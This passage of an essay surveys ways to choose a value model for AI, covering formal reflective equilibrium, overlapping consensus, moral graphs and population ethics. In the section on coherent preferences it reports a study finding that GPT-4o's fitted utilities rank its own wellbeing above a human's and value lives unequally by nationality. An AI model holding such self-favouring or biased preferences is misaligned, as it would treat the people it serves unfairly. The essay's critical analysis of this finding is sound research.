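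The person's commitments form a position that never contains both a sentence and its negation, though its sentences may conflict in less obvious ways. A theory is a position with no conflicts at all, and the sentences in it are its principles. The theory's content is everything that follows from its principles, including the principles themselves.

The model gives each combination of commitments and theory three scores. All three use the function G(*x*) = 1 − *x*². *N* is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations.

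- **Account** measures how well the theory T fits the commitments C. It is A = G(*D*/*N*), where *D* adds 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every implication of the theory on which the person has no commitment.
- **Systematicity** rewards a theory for deriving a lot from a little. It is S = G((*number of principles* − 1)/*size of content*), and an empty theory scores 0.
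- **Faithfulness** measures how much survives of the initial commitments C₀. It is F = G(*L*/*N*), where *L* is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

Because G squares its input, small departures reduce faithfulness only slightly. With seven sentences, losing one commitment lowers faithfulness by 1/49, and losing a second lowers it by a further 3/49.

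A weighted sum combines the three scores:

Z = 0.35 A + 0.55 S + 0.10 F

Beisbart and colleagues use these weights in their examples but don't claim they are the right ones. They leave open whether the method, the topic or the person should set them.

The process alternates between choosing the theory that gives the highest Z for the current commitments and choosing the commitments that give the highest Z for that theory. It breaks ties at random and stops when neither step changes anything. It always stops eventually because Z never falls and the number of combinations of theory and commitments is finite.

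The stopping point may not have the highest Z of all possible combinations, since each step changes only one half of the state. Beisbart and colleagues call a state a full reflective equilibrium if it has the highest Z and its theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

### Ana's five judgements

The original examples use abstract sentences. The version below keeps their logical links but adds invented moral content. The pool contains two principles, "always keep promises" and "always do the most good", and five judgements about Ana.

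| Judgement | Always keep promises | Always do the most good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She should help her neighbour move, as she promised | Implies it | Leaves it open |
| She should scatter her aunt's ashes at sea, as she promised, though donating the fare would do more good | Implies it | Denies it |
| She should drive her sister to hospital, as she promised | Implies it | Implies it |
| She should miss a coffee she promised a friend in order to help a badly injured stranger | Denies it | Implies it |
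| She should give blood when the hospital runs short | Leaves it open | Implies it |

Ana starts by accepting all five judgements and has no view on the principles. The process then runs as follows.

1. It picks a theory with two principles, "always do the most good" and "help the neighbour", for a Z of 0.970. "Always do the most good" alone would score 0.952. Using the five judgements themselves as the theory would score only 0.818, because they count as five principles.
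2. Ana adopts everything the theory implies, so she now denies that she should scatter the ashes. Z rises to 0.987.
3. The theory drops "help the neighbour", because having a single principle now outweighs the loss of fit. Z rises to 0.991.
4. Ana drops her judgement about the neighbour, and Z reaches 0.992. Nothing changes after that.

At the first step, "always keep promises" and "give blood" would have tied with the theory chosen. Choosing them instead also leads to an end state at 0.992, in which Ana drinks coffee instead of helping the bleeding stranger. Both end states are full equilibria.

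Most people would think something had gone wrong, since all five of Ana's judgements were sensible and she has lost two of them. A person in her position would look for a better principle, but the process can only choose from a fixed pool. The modeller could add "keep promises unless this would lead to a death, and give urgent help when it requires little sacrifice" to the pool. As a single sentence, this implies all five judgements and gives a perfect Z of 1.

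Suppose the modeller writes the two halves as separate sentences. A theory containing both still keeps all five judgements, but it scores 0.993, while a theory with one principle that gives up two judgements scores 0.995. Splitting the sentence has changed which theory scores best, although the process, starting from Ana's five judgements, would stop at the two-sentence theory and never reach the higher-scoring one. Swapping the weights on account and systematicity puts the two-sentence theory ahead again, by 0.996 to 0.995.

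Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for how complicated each principle is, and suggest keeping complicated ones out of the pool. Someone then has to decide which principles are too complicated, and judging from Ana's case, that decision can matter as much as anything the model calculates. The weights need defending for the same reason. Rewarding simplicity is reasonable when two theories fit a person's judgements equally well, but here it means rewarding Ana for abandoning judgements she had no other reason to doubt.

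### Few principles and few backups

Systematicity resembles derivability because a theory scores higher when a few principles yield much of its content, as a small basis does. In the earlier model of five values, a basis has three members, so as a theory it scores 1 − (2/5)², or 0.84. The model with one axiom about human flourishing scores 1, as does the circular model, in which any value yields the other four. Systematicity therefore doesn't distinguish between a theory that collapses when one sentence is removed and one that can recover that sentence. A theory with a single principle scores 1 even if nothing else follows from it.

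A theory with overlapping principles scores lower. Suppose two independent principles each imply the same five judgements, and Ana begins by accepting all seven sentences. Each judgement has two justifications, so it loses its support only if both principles are removed. Keeping both principles gives a Z of 0.989. Dropping one from the theory and from Ana's commitments raises Z to 0.998, because the gain in systematicity is larger than the loss in faithfulness. The process therefore drops one principle, and if the remaining one is mistaken, all five judgements lose their support.

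A philosopher might welcome this, because a theory with fewer principles often explains more. An engineer who worries about faulty premises would want to restore the second principle. They can use different models. The philosopher can explain the verdicts with the shorter theory, while the AI system keeps both principles for verdicts where an error would be disastrous. Alternatively, the modeller could add a fourth measure that rewards independent support, but would then have to justify another weight.

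### Different starting points

Ana reached two equilibria from one starting point. The original simulations suggest that the process often reaches a good end state, but not always. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random sets of initial commitments with the same seven sentences. It ended at the highest possible Z in 95% of cases, and 75% of those were full equilibria. When they kept their four original examples and varied the weights at random, the figures fell to 88% and 65%.

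Researchers have since run the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two random starting points for each. They gave a weight of 0.55 to account and 0.35 to systematicity. About half of the starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to exactly one. Two people with different starting points are much less likely to reach the same equilibrium. When each of the two starting points led to exactly one equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same only 27% of the time.

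Partial agreement was more common. Of the paired equilibria, 31% were compatible, meaning that someone could hold both without contradiction, compared with only 7% of the paired starting positions.

A further test tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and they produced only 22 different equilibria, so the method discards most positions. But for every sentence in all 30 sets, some starting point led to an equilibrium that contained the sentence and another led to one that contained its negation.

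These results come from tiny, random pools of sentences, and real topics are much larger. A pool of 25 sentences already has about 850 billion possible sets of commitments to compare. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tested four versions of the model and found that the results depended heavily on the weights and the size of the pool, so it drew no general conclusion about which performs best. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) used a different model in which every individual is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but still found it surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of them.

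According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon replies that people who reach different equilibria should look back for the point where they diverged. One of them may then find a decision they no longer accept. If neither does, Scanlon thinks the two views may be equally justified, a position he calls pluralism and distinguishes from relativism.

Pluralism is harder to accept for the designer of an AI system, because the system has to act. One option is to let the system act only where all the equilibria agree, and ask otherwise. Ana's two equilibria agree on only one of the five cases, the drive to the hospital, so the system would ask often. Another option is to look for principles that people with different equilibria can share. Rawls later called this an overlapping consensus.

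### Cruel but coherent

The formal model never uses the meaning of a sentence. If every sentence in Ana's pool were replaced with a cruel counterpart, so that "always keep promises" became "always betray people who trust you", all the scores would stay the same as long as the logical links did. A person who starts from the cruel judgements can therefore reach a full equilibrium without learning that anything is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planners and rewards rely on a similar symmetry.

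Critics raised this objection long before anyone formalised the method. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a person's confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think it credible, and that making it fit with other beliefs doesn't help if those are no more credible. Ellis and McBrayer call this the "garbage in, garbage out" objection in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium* (2019).

Defenders of coherence answer that someone who has compared many principles and removed contradictions usually has a more credible view than someone who has done neither. They add that a person with a fixed commitment to random killing is like a scientist with a fixed commitment to creationism, who may follow every procedure and still get absurd results. Scanlon denies that conscientiously reaching an equilibrium is enough to justify a person's view.

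This defends the method as something people can use on themselves. It is a weaker defence of using a coherence score to certify an AI system's values, because the cruel version would score just as high.

### Prejudice in the starting judgements

Moral judgements can be poor starting points even when they are far less extreme than approval of random killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and wording of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Peter Singer argues that some firm judgements are left over from our evolutionary past. In one version of the trolley problem, people refuse to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, though many would flip a switch with the same result. Singer's explanation is that our ancestors faced violence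 at close range but had no way to kill someone by flipping a switch, and he thinks this difference has no moral importance.

Wide reflective equilibrium can accommodate Singer's argument by treating it as a background theory and revising the judgements it discredits. Singer objects that a method which absorbs every criticism is close to empty. Scanlon concedes much of this objection but points out that the method still rules out declaring a class of judgements justified in advance or excluding one from consideration altogether.

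Filtering the inputs has its own risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a person with far-right commitments who also feels some pull towards equality, but without much confidence. Rawls's confidence filter would discard the pull towards equality and keep the far-right commitments. The formal model might treat them alike, since it gives all commitments the same weight. Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for confidence would be easy to add, which would make the model more realistic but would probably make this person harder to reform.

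Designers have to decide which moral judgements to count. Counting all of them would include prejudices, but any filter relies on standards that are themselves partly moral. It seems better to use a light filter, such as dropping judgements that rest on factual mistakes, and to run the process from several starting points. If removing one doubtful judgement changes a verdict, that verdict deserves closer examination.

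### Which candidates fail

This criterion mostly rules out particular models rather than whole formalisms. A utility function that counts only Ana's income fails because it implies that she should abandon an injured stranger for a large enough fee, and she is unlikely to stop believing that this would be wrong. A function that counts only total happiness is harder to reject. It conflicts with many people's judgements about promises, but convinced utilitarians revise those judgements and reach their own reflective equilibrium.

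A strictly ranked list of values fails if promises come first, because keeping a promise to meet for coffee would then outrank helping a stranger in urgent need. Putting urgent help first solves that case, but then the slightest urgent need overrides the most solemn promise. The list would need exceptions, and with enough of them it would no longer be a simple ranking.

Sezener's reward programs might match every judgement Ana makes, but they have no readable principles for her to weigh against those judgements, so she can only accept or reject their verdicts one at a time. Schwartz's taxonomy gives no verdicts that she could compare with her own judgements.

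Moral graphs start close to considered judgements, but they lack a general theory that could show a participant that two of their choices conflict. Agreed norms can depart further from considered judgements. For example, neighbours may all accept a rule that the newest resident takes out everyone's rubbish, even though each privately thinks it unjust.

### Coherent preferences in language models

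*Utility Engineering* (2025) is a test case for the difference between coherent values and good ones. Mazeika and co-authors asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a single utility scale to the answers. The answers of larger and more capable models fitted such a scale better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

On the scale fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and the model's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American. Few people would endorse either ranking on reflection.

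In this study, coherence means only that a model's preferences fit together. The criterion in this section also requires agreement with judgements that people hold after reflection. A model's preferences can fit together and still conflict with those judgements, as with the cruel version of Ana's pool. If the measurements are right, greater coherence makes the problem worse, because a consistent bias influences many decisions in the same direction, whereas random errors partly cancel out.

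The accuracy of the measurements is less certain. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a 2025 paper by Khan and co-authors that tested three assumptions behind surveys comparing language models' values with those of human cultures: that the result reflects the model and not the design of the test, that agreement with a culture on some topics predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. Khan and co-authors found that all three assumptions failed. In some cases, the apparent alignment came from how they had set up the evaluation.

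Li also cites 2024 work by Rozen and co-authors, in which language models showed the structure of values that psychologists find in people, but only when the prompt described a person for the model to imitate. Without such a description, the models' values seemed to depend on the prompt.

Khan and co-authors' criticism is of cultural surveys, so it doesn't directly refute Mazeika and co-authors, but the survey problems suggest checking for similar ones in forced choices. A model forced to choose between saving people in two countries can't answer that the lives count equally, so any slight tendency to favour a particular wording or position is recorded as a preference.

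Converting a model's answers into exchange rates can make a small preference look large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's fitted utility rises by only 0.1 each time the number of lives saved grows tenfold. A difference of 0.1 between two countries then becomes an exchange rate of ten lives to one. It might be more accurate to say that the model hardly responds to the number of lives, which is also alarming but is a different fault.

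Testers could distinguish between these explanations by adding an option for "equally important", reversing the order of the choices, and rewording the outcomes. If the model then treats the lives as equal, the original ranking was mostly a product of the forced choice. If the ranking persists, testers should check whether it also appears in practical tasks, such as dividing a relief budget between two countries. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its exchange rates may not hold for current systems.

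## Acceptability to people who disagree

A model can cohere with everything a person believes on reflection and still be unacceptable to other people. This hardly matters if the model only runs that person's calendar, but it does if a whole town depends on it. A model is acceptable to a group, for a particular use, if every member could endorse that use from within their own moral view, even without believing the model is true or liking all its verdicts.

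The phrase "could endorse" is hard to interpret. A survey shows what people endorse today, but someone may refuse because of a factual mistake, or agree because they are tired of arguing. Philosophers therefore often ask what people would endorse after hearing the arguments, which a vote can't settle.

### Agreement for different reasons

Suppose a block of flats gets an AI assistant that handles the post. Miriam thinks private letters are sacred, Tom thinks snooping makes people miserable, and Lena thinks her letters are her property. They may never agree on what makes an action wrong, but all three accept that the assistant must not read their letters. John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral or religious views endorse the same principles for a limited subject, each for their own reasons. He contrasted it with a truce, which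 either side would break if it became strong enough.

An overlapping consensus is agreement between people, whereas overlapping justifications are several reasons inside one model. A model can have either without the other. For example, the assistant's model may contain only the premise that letters are off limits. If a software update deletes that premise, the model no longer contains any support for the verdict, even though Miriam, Tom and Lena still agree on it.

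Now suppose the model also forbids meat in the kitchen because of animal suffering, the climate, the cost and the residents' health. These justifications overlap because they support the same ban from separate premises, any of which could be false while the others were true. But Samir can't accept the ban because his family eats lamb at a religious feast, so there is no consensus.

Copying the residents' three reasons about letters into the model would give it both properties, but it might reduce agreement. Lena accepts the rule but might object to an assistant that treats letters as sacred.

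### Three fair processes

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (not the Gabriel in the dialogue with davidad) applied Rawls's idea to AI in 2020. He doubted that any existing theory contains the whole truth about morality. The main Western theories either have strongly counterintuitive implications in known cases or leave too much open. Even if someone found the true theory, evidence and argument probably wouldn't persuade everyone else, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. He concluded that designers should look for a fair way to choose principles rather than for the true theory, and he explored three ways of doing so.

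One way to find values that people who disagree can accept is to look for principles that already have an overlapping consensus, meaning that people with different moral views support them for their own reasons. Human rights are a good candidate, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them. Rights against being harmed have wide support, but they don't specify what an AI system should aim for. Rights to goods such as health care and education give more guidance but have less support.

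Codes of ethics for AI are another candidate. In a 2019 review of 84 codes, Jobin and co-authors found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the codes differed a good deal on what these words meant, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. Two groups that both endorse fairness agree on little beyond the word if one means unbiased procedures and the other means a fair share of the benefits.

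Another process is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Iason Gabriel thought people choosing this way would probably want AI to be safe, and perhaps to stay under human control. More tentatively, he suggested they would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

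The last process is social choice, which combines individual views by voting or by adding up preferences. Majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of residents rank privacy first, then safety, then convenience; another third rank safety first, then convenience, then privacy; and the rest rank convenience first, then privacy, then safety. Two thirds then prefer privacy to safety, two thirds safety to convenience, and two thirds convenience to privacy. Kenneth Arrow and later economists proved that every method of combining rankings violates some condition that seems mild and reasonable.

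The three processes can give different answers to the same question. In a hypothetical town of ten people, an AI system allocates home help. Plan A gives each of the six healthy residents six hours a week and the four disabled residents nothing. Plan B gives everyone three hours a week, but delivers fewer hours in total because the helpers travel further.

- **Overlapping consensus:** Everyone might agree, for different reasons, that nobody should go without help to eat and wash. This rules out plan A but doesn't show that plan B is the best alternative.
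- **Veil of ignorance:** Someone with an equal chance of being any resident would expect 3.6 hours under plan A and 3 under plan B. A gambler would choose plan A. A cautious person, like the people in Rawls's thought experiment, would choose plan B.
- **Social choice:** Plan A wins a vote by six to four, and it also wins if the system simply adds up the hours.

Choosing a fair process is also a moral decision, but people may find it easier to agree on a process than on a theory of what is good.

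### Norms for each role

In a 2022 talk, Tan Zhi-Xuan presented contractualism as an approach to alignment. Most AI systems have a particular role, so people can agree on norms for that role without agreeing on everything they value. An energy grid might have to be efficient and fair to all citizens. Hiring software might have to avoid discrimination, and a personal assistant might have to protect its user's privacy and refuse to help the user attack someone.

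No list of norms covers every case, so Zhi-Xuan compared norms to contracts with missing terms and distinguished three ways of following them. Suppose an assistant's only rule is to keep its user's medical records confidential, and an ambulance crew asks about allergies while the user is unconscious. An assistant that merely complies will refuse. One that also looks for implied terms will tell the crew, because almost anyone who accepted the rule would have wanted that exception. The third and most demanding way is to understand what the rule is for and suggest a better one. Zhi-Xuan wanted AI systems to propose such changes but leave the decision to people.

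Zhi-Xuan judged norms by whether a society's members would agree to them after deliberating rationally and justifying their proposals to one another, not by whether the society already follows them. One commenter objected that a majority could agree on norms that let 60% of the public exploit the other 40%. The commenter argued that requiring unanimity doesn't help, because people will always disagree reasonably about basic moral questions, so the system would never receive any norms. Some things therefore have to count as obviously wrong before deliberation begins.

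Plan A probably fails Zhi-Xuan's standard, since nobody could justify it to the four residents who get nothing. But the commenter thought the result depended heavily on what "rational and mutually justifiable deliberation" means. If the six healthy residents say that plan A is justified because they pay more tax, someone has to decide whether that is a reasonable argument.

Another commenter argued that rules written for people work only because everyone involved has human habits and limits. The same rules would probably fail in a society of octopuses, even if the octopuses had studied humans. The commenter's own example was lobbying. A town might let anyone write to the council as often as they like because few people write more than one letter a year. An AI system could send 50,000 different, persuasive letters in an afternoon without breaking the rule.

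Zhi-Xuan thought this objection would be strong only once AI systems ran most of the economy. Until then they would mostly help people with existing tasks, and societies would have time to adjust their norms gradually. Zhi-Xuan called this a big "if". The argument also seems too optimistic about the letters, because one determined user with a single assistant could overwhelm the council long before AI systems ran the economy.

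### Six criteria for a shared target

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to collect agreement from real people. Their paper *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* proposes the moral graph and six criteria that an alignment target must meet.

| Criterion | Why a target needs it | Evidence from the trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-grained | New doctors and new parents develop values that no short list of principles contains | Every link specifies a context, and every card lists what to pay attention to |
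| Generalisable | AI systems will meet situations that no human has faced, such as talking to hundreds of millions of people | Participants approved 38.3% of the cards from other scenarios and 38.2% of those from their own |
| Scalable | AI companies won't use a target that gets worse as more people take part | A value common among people who had faced the abortion decision rose in the ranking as participation grew |
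| Robust | Political factions and rich outsiders will try to capture the target | People who began with slogans felt as well represented as everyone else |
| Legitimate | Staff at a few companies now shape the values, and a public process has to withstand scrutiny | 89.1% of participants felt well represented |
| Auditable | People need to check what a value means and how it got into the target | Anyone can trace a winning value back to what participants said |

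Some of this evidence is weak. The generalisability result may show that the cards transfer well, or that they are so agreeable that people approve them anywhere. The software also chose the cards it showed partly by their similarity to the participant's own value, which makes approval more likely in any scenario. The robustness test covered sincere people who repeat slogans, but the paper leaves hackers and other malicious actors to later work.

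Klingefjord and colleagues compare the moral graph with a constitution that the AI company Anthropic built from public votes on short statements. The statements that won broad support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". People with opposite views can all accept such statements because they don't require anything in particular, a problem Iason Gabriel also noticed in codes of ethics.

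### Cards, stories and links

The moral graph uses a narrow definition of values, which is meant to avoid empty agreement. It comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who held that values are criteria people use to make choices and are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes.

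A values card lists what a person pays attention to when using a value to make a choice. "Honesty" corresponds to several cards. One person checks how strong the evidence is for what they are saying, another considers how the listener might misread it, and a third notices whether the words feel true to who they are. An AI system could follow any of these cards more easily than the word "honesty", and two people can see whether they share a value by comparing their cards.

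Participants then compare cards. A new value is wiser than an old one in a given context if people who learn to choose by the new value no longer need the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else. GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from one value to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser. In one story, a parent who wanted to instil discipline realises that the child's sense of achievement is what mattered, and that curiosity is a better way to achieve it. If most participants agree that the parent became wiser, the graph gains a link from discipline to curiosity.

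PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, then finds the winning values. A card scores highly if other high-scoring cards link to it. Suppose ten people judge that being reliable is wiser than taking good opportunities, and six judge that keeping promises that still serve their purpose is wiser than being reliable. Counting votes would put reliability first. With PageRank's usual settings, "good opportunities" scores 0.18, "reliable" 0.34 and "promises that still serve their purpose" 0.47, because support for "reliable" also counts towards the card ranked above it. This assumes that people who rank "reliable" above "good opportunities" would also accept "promises that still serve their purpose". Klingefjord and colleagues say this seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research.

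### What the participants approved

The trial involved 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions put to ChatGPT: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what a good answer should take into account and wrote a card. Participants then judged which other cards were wise, and read three stories.

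The process took about 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a card. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle. At the end, 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. In two comparison studies, groups of 300 people voted on one another's short statements. The moral graph scored higher on every relevant question, though this may be because talking with an attentive chatbot is more pleasant than voting on a list.

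The researchers also showed participants where their own value stood in the graph, between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Of those asked, 89% thought the position was fair. An appendix describes the same figure as the share of people who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, because someone can think the position is fair and still prefer their own value.

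A figure of 89% does not show that every group found the result acceptable. The remaining 11% would be about 55 people out of 500. That might matter little if they were scattered at random, but if most of them belonged to one religious minority, the graph would have failed the people whose agreement was hardest to get. The links have a similar weakness, because a majority of participants is enough to create a link.

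The stories could also have influenced the judgements, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could check this by giving half the participants a story in which the parent moves from curiosity to discipline. If those participants also called the parent wiser, the links would reflect GPT-4's writing more than the participants' values.

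One published interview shows how a disagreement can go unrecorded. A Christian participant began by saying that abortion is murder. After several questions, the chatbot offered her a card that would have ChatGPT help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow another faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, and she accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians". The card mentions only "the user", however, and the researchers intended the graph to guide a model that talks to everybody. A winning value in the same part of the graph would have ChatGPT consider each person's own relationship with their faith, which is close to what she had objected to.

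Klingefjord and colleagues expect this method to fail for some conflicts, especially those about who gets power over whom. They omitted about 4% of cases because they found no value that both sides considered wiser. They suggest handling such conflicts with separate personalised models or another method, such as voting.

Participants judged a process and a graph, not the behaviour of an AI system trained on that graph. Klingefjord and colleagues say that full legitimacy would also depend on what the public thought of that behaviour. In 2024 they were training a model on a larger graph. The following year they joined Tan Zhi-Xuan, Iason Gabriel and others in proposing thick models of value, which include both the lists on values cards and contractualist reasoning. Edelman and colleagues extend the aim of alignment from AI systems to the institutions around them. In one of their examples, a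 user's wish for real connection becomes an engagement figure for the software, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market. A target that the public had approved could be replaced by commercial measures in the same way if the company using it still made its money from clicks.

The collaboration makes sense because both approaches depend on reasons. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them in reverse. If the first group's reason is that free speech helps people find the truth, and the second group's is that abuse drives people out of the debate, they might agree on a rule that allows harsh criticism but not threats.

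### Understanding what one accepts

Agreement is worth less if people don't understand what they are agreeing to. Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, argue that everyone affected by a model should be able to draw meaningful conclusions from it about the values it represents and about the real world. They propose four aims for designers, which the home-help system can illustrate.

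- **Value fidelity** means working out what a value amounts to in one setting and keeping the model there. A measure of fairness that suits home help may not suit parole decisions.
- **Accuracy** covers what the variables stand for as well as the model's predictions. The system may count the hours that helpers are on duty, though residents care about the help they receive.
- **Value legibility** means that effects with moral importance either appear in the model or get attention some other way. If residents find it humiliating to prove every month that they are disabled, a model that counts only hours won't register this.
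- **Value contestation** means treating built-in judgements as open to dispute. Someone decided who counts as disabled, and residents should be able to challenge the definition.

Fish and Stark also want designers to ask first whether to build the model at all, and the people most affected to represent their own interests in the design. Had the four disabled residents done so, they would probably have spotted the fault in plan A at the first meeting.

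Requiring that everyone affected understand the model would rule out most current AI systems, because few people could draw any conclusion from a reward model with billions of parameters. A town could meet a weaker version of this requirement by showing each resident which rule and which facts produced their allocation, and letting them appeal. That wouldn't explain the whole model, but it would let people find mistakes that affect them.

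### If rational people never converge

Much work on alignment assumes that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from pressure would end up with the same ethics. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, but they present the paper's argument as their own opinion.

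Leibo and colleagues compare the convergence axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They suspect that researchers can likewise drop convergence and still have a workable approach to AI safety. They think researchers should drop it because some disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have. People also can't always tell which of their own rules matter for cooperation and which are arbitrary, since breaking either kind brings the same disapproval. And communities differ on what counts as a good argument. Some trust experiments, others a sacred text or the advice of elders, so a debate between them may have no agreed way to end.

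This evidence is a good argument against relying on convergence in practice, but it doesn't refute the axiom, which is about conditions that nobody has ever met. The simulations of reflective equilibrium give some support to the argument, since different starting points often led to different equilibria. The moral graph trial seems to be evidence for convergence, because its participants mostly agreed on which values were wiser, but they were all Americans reading stories written by GPT-4.

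Leibo and colleagues would ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values. They want AI systems to behave appropriately for their setting, so that a comedy-writing assistant can risk a joke that would be unacceptable from technical support. They would give systems more information about their surroundings, let communities adapt them to local norms, have them keep learning from approval and disapproval, and share control among many overlapping authorities.

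The usual objection to this kind of proposal is that a community's norms may be cruel to some of its members. Leibo and colleagues reply that communities could customise their systems only within the limits of the wider society, and that societies would need shared procedures such as courts and negotiation. But somebody has to set those limits, and people with different moral views will have to live with them. This looks much like a search for an overlapping consensus on procedures instead of values.

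Leibo and colleagues also point out that societies can remain stable without agreement, through habit, self-interest or force. One of their examples is the federal government's enforcement of desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools. Many white Southerners rejected desegregation, and they could have vetoed it if it had needed to be acceptable to everyone.

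Contractualists can answer that the segregationists' rejection was unreasonable. But a designer who decides which objections are reasonable makes the kind of moral judgement that a fair process was supposed to avoid. The designer could at least keep that judgement narrow, for example by ignoring only objections that deny other people an equal right to object. The segregationists' objection would fail this test, while Samir's objection to the meat ban and the vegetarians' objection to his lamb would both pass.

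### Which candidates people could accept

A utility function fitted to one person will rarely be acceptable as a target for many people. Adding up everyone's utilities gives each person a say, but it can still favour plan A. A ranked list of rules fails if a contested religious rule comes first. A list that begins with "endanger nobody" would have a better chance, but it could lose support once people had to decide whether a fetus or an animal counts as somebody.

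Schwartz's taxonomy meets this criterion only trivially, because it contains no verdicts for anyone to reject. Sezener's reward programs would fail Fish and Stark's condition, since the people affected couldn't read them. Agreed norms and moral graphs do best, which is expected because their designers had this criterion in mind. They still need to be checked for people who went along with the result without endorsing it, as the neighbours did with the rubbish rule.

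## Conflicts between criteria and tests of candidate models

Suppose a designer starts with sixteen candidate models and four criteria, and each criterion rejects half of the models. If the criteria are independent, so that passing one makes a model no more or less likely to pass another, then on average 16 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1 model passes all four. If every model has an even chance of passing each criterion, exactly one model passes all four only about 38% of the time. None passes 36% of the time, and two or more pass 26% of the time.

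If all four criteria reject the same eight of the sixteen models, eight remain, and the last three criteria add nothing. Something similar happens with Sezener's reward programs, which do badly on overlap, coherence and acceptability all because nobody can read them. Sixteen is also a very small number of candidates, since changing a weight in a utility function from 0.60 to 0.61 gives a new model. Reducing a million models to one would take twenty independent criteria that each reject half.

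If the criteria are inconsistent, no model satisfies them all. This may be hard to notice, because any two of the criteria can still be compatible. Suppose there are three models and three criteria, and each model fails a different criterion. For any two criteria, one model satisfies both, but no model satisfies all three. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox*, similarly describe the classic impossibility theorems about voting as cases where each condition is satisfied by some decisions, but no decision satisfies them all.

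Most criteria for models of values can be met to different degrees, so conflicts between them are usually trade-offs rather than outright contradictions. For example, a theory can score higher on the weighted sum in the formal model of reflective equilibrium by dropping the backups that overlap requires. Coherence with considered judgements can produce a contradiction, though, because the judgements may be inconsistent with one another. The best-known case concerns how many people there should be.

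### Ten people, then twenty

Let a welfare of 0 stand for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Suppose one population has ten people at welfare 100, and a second has the same ten people, still at 100, plus ten more at 20. The extra people have lives worth living and nobody else loses anything, so adding them doesn't seem to make things worse. A third population has twenty people at 70. It seems better than the second because it has a higher total (1,400 instead of 1,200), a higher average (70 instead of 60) and no inequality. Together, these judgments imply that twenty people at 70 are better than ten at 100.

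Many people could accept that, but the argument can be repeated. The next round adds twenty people at 14 to the twenty at 70, then levels everyone at 49. Each round doubles the population and lowers welfare by 30%. After thirteen rounds there are 81,920 people with a welfare of just under 1, so their lives are barely worth living. By the same reasoning, this population is better than the original ten. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the argument in 1984, called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

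Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, sets out the four principles that clash:

1. **Mere addition.** Adding people with positive welfare, without affecting anyone else, doesn't make a population worse.
2. **Non-antiegalitarianism.** If two populations are the same size, and one has both higher average welfare and more equality, that one is better.
3. **Transitivity.** If one population is better than another, and that one is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
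4. **Denial of the Repugnant Conclusion.** A population of at least ten billion people with very good lives is better than a much larger one whose members' lives are barely worth living.

A model that adds up welfare satisfies the first three principles and violates the fourth. Under a model that ranks populations by average welfare, the first step fails, because adding the ten people at 20 lowers the average from 100 to 60. But this model also implies that adding one person in agony, at −100, would be better than adding those ten, because the average would fall only to about 82.

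### Five conditions that form a loop

Weakening the principles a little does little to resolve the conflict, as the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has shown in much of his work. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, Arrhenius (1999) replaced mere addition with much weaker conditions and proved that no ranking of populations satisfies all five of his resulting conditions.

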